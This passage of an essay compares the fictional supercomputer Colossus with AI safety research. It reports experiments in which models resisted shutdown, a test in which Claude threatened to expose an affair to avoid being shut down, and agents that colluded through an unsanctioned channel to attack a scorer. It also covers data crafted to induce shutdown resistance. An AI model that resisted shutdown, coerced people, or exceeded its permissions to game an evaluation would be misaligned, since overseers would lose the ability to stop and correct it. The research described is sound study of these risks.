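A more doubtful Colossus would not necessarily have been safe, because the result is fragile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. The human knows which value the risky option has and can advise the machine. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54, so it takes the risky option whatever the human says. This disaster happens in only 5% of all cases, but it lowers the average result by 2.5 points in a game where the best possible result is 2.

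Giving the human a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine ignores that too. If the designers hard-wire the machine to obey the command, the human can average 0.9, unless the machine finds a way to avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey concludes that designers still need a working shutdown button, preferably one that depends only on a small piece of code they have checked.

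A badly worded objective could have the same effect as the wrong sign. Colossus might have been very unsure how to prevent war and willing to learn about it from its makers. But if its objective gave no weight to self-government, their objections to losing it would have taught Colossus nothing relevant to that objective. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with a machine whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The machine might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

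### The missing switch

Noessel finds most of the film believable, but not the idea that its scientists and engineers would make Colossus impossible to unplug. He admits that deciding who can pull the plug, and when, is not trivial, but he thinks we need a panic button until we get good at making AI. The technology site Hackaday takes much the same lesson from films like this one, that nobody should build a killer computer without an off switch they can reach.

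Pynadath had offered an answer twelve years before Noessel asked, by comparing Colossus with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An astronaut can shut down the higher functions of HAL, which comes from a space programme, whereas Colossus comes from a military programme whose sponsors wanted to keep people out, presumably the Soviets. Pynadath jokingly advises designers of evil computers to seek sponsors who are "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself".

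Pynadath's answer fits the story well. In the novel, one of the government's main arguments for Colossus is that it is impervious to attack, and an off switch would be an obvious target for a spy. A switch would also weaken the deterrent, since an enemy might hope to frighten the President into using it. But this explains only why the sponsors would not want a switch that an enemy could find, not why Forbin, who has doubts about the whole project, did not keep a secret way of stopping the machine.

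Noessel suggests repairing the plot with a few lines of dialogue in which Markham says they had inhibitors for this sort of thing and Forbin replies that Colossus must have got around them. That would make the builders look less foolish and Colossus a clearer case of shutdown resistance. It would also change the builders' mistake from deliberately giving up control to trusting safeguards that failed.

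Even an off switch might not have saved Colossus's creators. Colossus could have threatened to destroy a city if anyone went near the switch, just as it used missiles to get its link to Guardian back. The switch would have had to work before Colossus could launch anything, and Guardian would still have had the Soviet missiles.

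## Where the comparison with real AI systems fails

*Review of Colossus by D.F. Jones* (2026), on the book blog Speculiction, contrasts Colossus, which acts for itself, with current AI. It describes current AI as "entirely subservient", waiting for somebody to ask it for something. This description fits chatbots better than AI agents, some of which have kept working after people told them to stop. Other differences between Colossus and real systems matter more.

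### Written goals and learned goals

On the usual reading, Forbin's team gave Colossus a purpose, and everything it does follows from that purpose. Large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and agents, don't get their character this way. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing to predict text. In a second stage, called post-training, they use smaller sets of examples and graded exercises to make it behave like an assistant. Its dispositions result from both stages, and the developers have to run tests to find out what they are.

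A model that has learned from so much human writing usually understands what people mean by a request, which makes the Midas error look less likely. If you asked one how to prevent war, you would not have to add that you don't want to live under a dictator. According to AISafety.info, some people therefore expect less of this kind of misalignment, but the site describes the question as actively debated.

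The best reply is that a system can understand an intention without acting on it. Colossus seems to understand Forbin. It knows that he objects to its control and predicts that he will come to accept it. A better grasp of human wishes would have made it more effective at controlling people.

Learned dispositions can also fail in ways that written instructions do not. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

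*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later account of the problem, attributes it mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chat, without the software tools that agents use, and it did not carry over to settings with those tools. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the AI advised people who faced dilemmas, worked just as well.

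Forbin could have looked for the error by rereading his instructions, but Anthropic had no faulty sentence to find. Better training has not ended such failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

People still give AI agents written goals in prompts, so Wiener's advice to check the purpose put into the machine applies there too. The best-known experiment on shutdown depends on a prompt that combines two requests.

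### Asking a model to stop

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published that experiment in 2025. Its researchers asked thirteen language models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

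In those runs, the models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept being shut down. When the researchers added such an instruction to the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they specified that the instruction applied even if it meant interrupting the task, and to 2% only when they stated that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

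Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the prompt left it unclear which instruction took priority. They rewrote it to state the priority and explain what complying involved. All three models they tested then stopped resisting, even when the prompt said that a newer model would replace the current one. Every model also complied when the shutdown notice came after the maths was finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested another source of confusion, since it often raised the possibility that getting past the notice was the real puzzle.

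A one-week student project that BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, published on its blog got the same result on a small scale. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with the DeepMind ones. (No failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

These results are good evidence against a survival instinct but weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require one. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is doing what Omohundro's chess robot does, on a very small scale. But an extra sentence in the prompt was enough to stop this behaviour, whereas nothing Forbin says to Colossus has any such effect. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task, which involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen.

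*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the newest results. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of software work and recorded how a model responded. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator. Seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings and ten insertion points made 63,000 tests. Overall, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third, Terminal-Bench 2.

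They also ran tests without the signature check, and others with a fake stop request hidden in a file the model had to read. The model should keep working when the request is fake. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
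| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The last column covers an enemy using the off switch, which Colossus's sponsors would have worried about. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped for its operator, but it usually stopped for an impostor too. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the impostors, but when it had no way to verify requests, it also ignored nearly a quarter of the real ones. Giving the model a way to verify requests, which Colossus's builders did not try, helps a great deal.

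Confirming that a shutdown request is genuine does not always help. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine and still asked to delay the shutdown, saying it had finished its work but not yet submitted it. Other models carried on without giving a reason.

The best current models nearly always stop when the request is clear and they can verify it, but none of the seven tested stopped every time. The tests also have two large gaps, both of which Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. And the models were pursuing goals from a prompt, so the tests provide little evidence about a model that had picked up a goal of its own in training. Both gaps apply to Colossus, since it frightens people out of trying to stop it and no longer takes its goals from anyone.

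### Machines acting together

The nearest real event to Colossus's link with Guardian came in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by researchers from the AI evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

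Colossus and Guardian ended up ruling the world. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, which puts the incident closer to specification gaming than to a bid for power. They also worked for one company, whereas Jones's machines were built by enemy countries and might have been expected to remain enemies. Still, the incident makes one part of the story less far-fetched. Systems that nobody designed to cooperate can start cooperating once they find a way to communicate, even if they aren't seeking power.

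### What Colossus runs on

Cliff Potts, an editor who writes about technology, recalls in WPS News' *Skynet, Colossus, and the Problem With Science-Fiction Apocalypses* (2026) that an acquaintance once joked that somebody could beat Colossus by pouring a glass of water into its cooling equipment. Potts admits that this might not work on the fortress in the film, but he thinks the joke points to a real weakness. Colossus needs electricity, cooling, processors and communications to operate, and it can threaten people only because people put nuclear weapons under its command.

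Potts's objection about infrastructure works better against Skynet, which starts a nuclear war that could destroy the power stations and factories it needs. Colossus has its own reactor in the film, and it takes over the human economy instead of destroying it. Potts concedes that a machine might not need independent infrastructure if it could persuade, deceive or coerce people into maintaining what it has, which is roughly what Colossus does.

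Colossus can coerce people only because it controls the missiles, and Potts thinks the real question is why anyone gave it authority they could not safely take back. The rest of the story could not happen without that decision, so the comparison with real AI depends heavily on whether a state would ever make a similar one.

Jones's President gives a computer control of nuclear weapons because it is calm, logical and hard to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggest another motive in *Out of the Loop*. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can hit back is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be close to suicide. A leader who hands the decision to a machine makes the threat more believable, because fear of retaliation will not stop the machine unless somebody has programmed it to take retaliation into account. They compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver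 throws the steering wheel out of the car, so the other driver has to swerve.

Researchers tested the idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Everyone read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO not to help, and the researchers varied the kind of threat. Explicit nuclear threats worked better than vague ones. Automated threats had some advantage over explicit threats that left the decision to a human, but the evidence was inconsistent across the three studies. The public samples, though not the politicians, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

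Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that nuclear states may have an incentive to automate nuclear launch, and they warn against doing it. Their experiments measure how people respond to the threat of automated launch, but don't show that a government would build such a system. The argument supports the earlier point that an off switch would weaken Colossus as a deterrent. It also makes the Soviets' behavior look odd, because an automated system deters only opponents who know about it, and the Soviets kept Guardian secret until Colossus found it.

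The Soviet Union built a partial precedent for Colossus, a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a bunker. Automating this was alarming, but Perimeter covered only one situation and left the last step to a person. Colossus controls the whole arsenal in all situations, and no person has to approve a launch.

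Another Soviet program, VRYAN, shows that a computer can do harm without any authority to launch weapons. It estimated the risk of an American first strike, and the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

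Governments at least say they would not go as far as Jones's President. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both countries keep to it, "involved" is so loose that the presence of one official would satisfy it.

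### Stories as evidence, and as training data

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, gave the general case against arguing from stories. A novelist chooses events mainly because they make a good story, and only secondarily for how likely they are. The novelist also has to pick one sequence of events, so a story cannot express a 5% chance that something will happen. Readers then remember the story almost as if it were a historical case, and start their thinking about the future from there.

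Much of what makes Colossus frightening comes from Jones's choices as a novelist. Colossus wins because he decided that every plan against it would fail, so its victory is no evidence that a real machine would win. A story can still show that a set of assumptions is consistent, or make a possibility vivid enough for somebody to examine properly, but that examination has to use evidence from outside the story.

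Yudkowsky was worried about how stories affect human readers. Language models also learn from text, including many stories about computers that turn on their makers. If a model learns from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, a story written as a warning could make the behavior it describes more likely.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including science fiction characters such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a tempting choice. The AIs behaved badly in the documents given to one version and well in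 those given to the other. All four versions then answered questions that offered an AI one good and one bad course of action. The artificial documents covered the situations in only some of these questions.

| Training text | Chose the bad action, situations covered | Chose the bad action, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
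| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added bad examples had a modest effect, and only in situations they described. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did, although Tice and colleagues also found ways of adding such text that left a lasting increase. The good examples had a much larger effect, which persisted after post-training. Existing text about AI therefore probably makes models somewhat worse, but adding good examples is an easier remedy than removing every copy of *Colossus* from the training data.

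The experiment cannot show how much fiction is to blame, because the filter removed news and research along with the novels, and the artificial documents included papers and lectures as well as stories. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they chose between two answers, which is very different from taking actions.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, and that in the blackmail test it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character its makers had trained. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail, improved its behavior. A larger set, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude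 to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that better stories help, but much weaker evidence that bad stories caused the bad behavior, because good stories could reduce it even if it had another cause.

The text that models learn from is also less gloomy about AI than this suggests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that the real chatbots in this text are overwhelmingly well behaved, whereas discussion of future superintelligence dwells on misalignment. A model that thinks of itself as a chatbot therefore has mostly good examples to follow, while one that came to see itself as a superintelligence would have examples like Colossus. Nobody has tested this directly.

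Harmful training text also doesn't have to mention AI. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They collected 6,575 such sets, covering eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Because they searched for this data deliberately, the number is not an estimate of how often it occurs by accident. But the data is hard to spot. Machine-learning researchers who read samples and tried to predict a behaviour the data would produce were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
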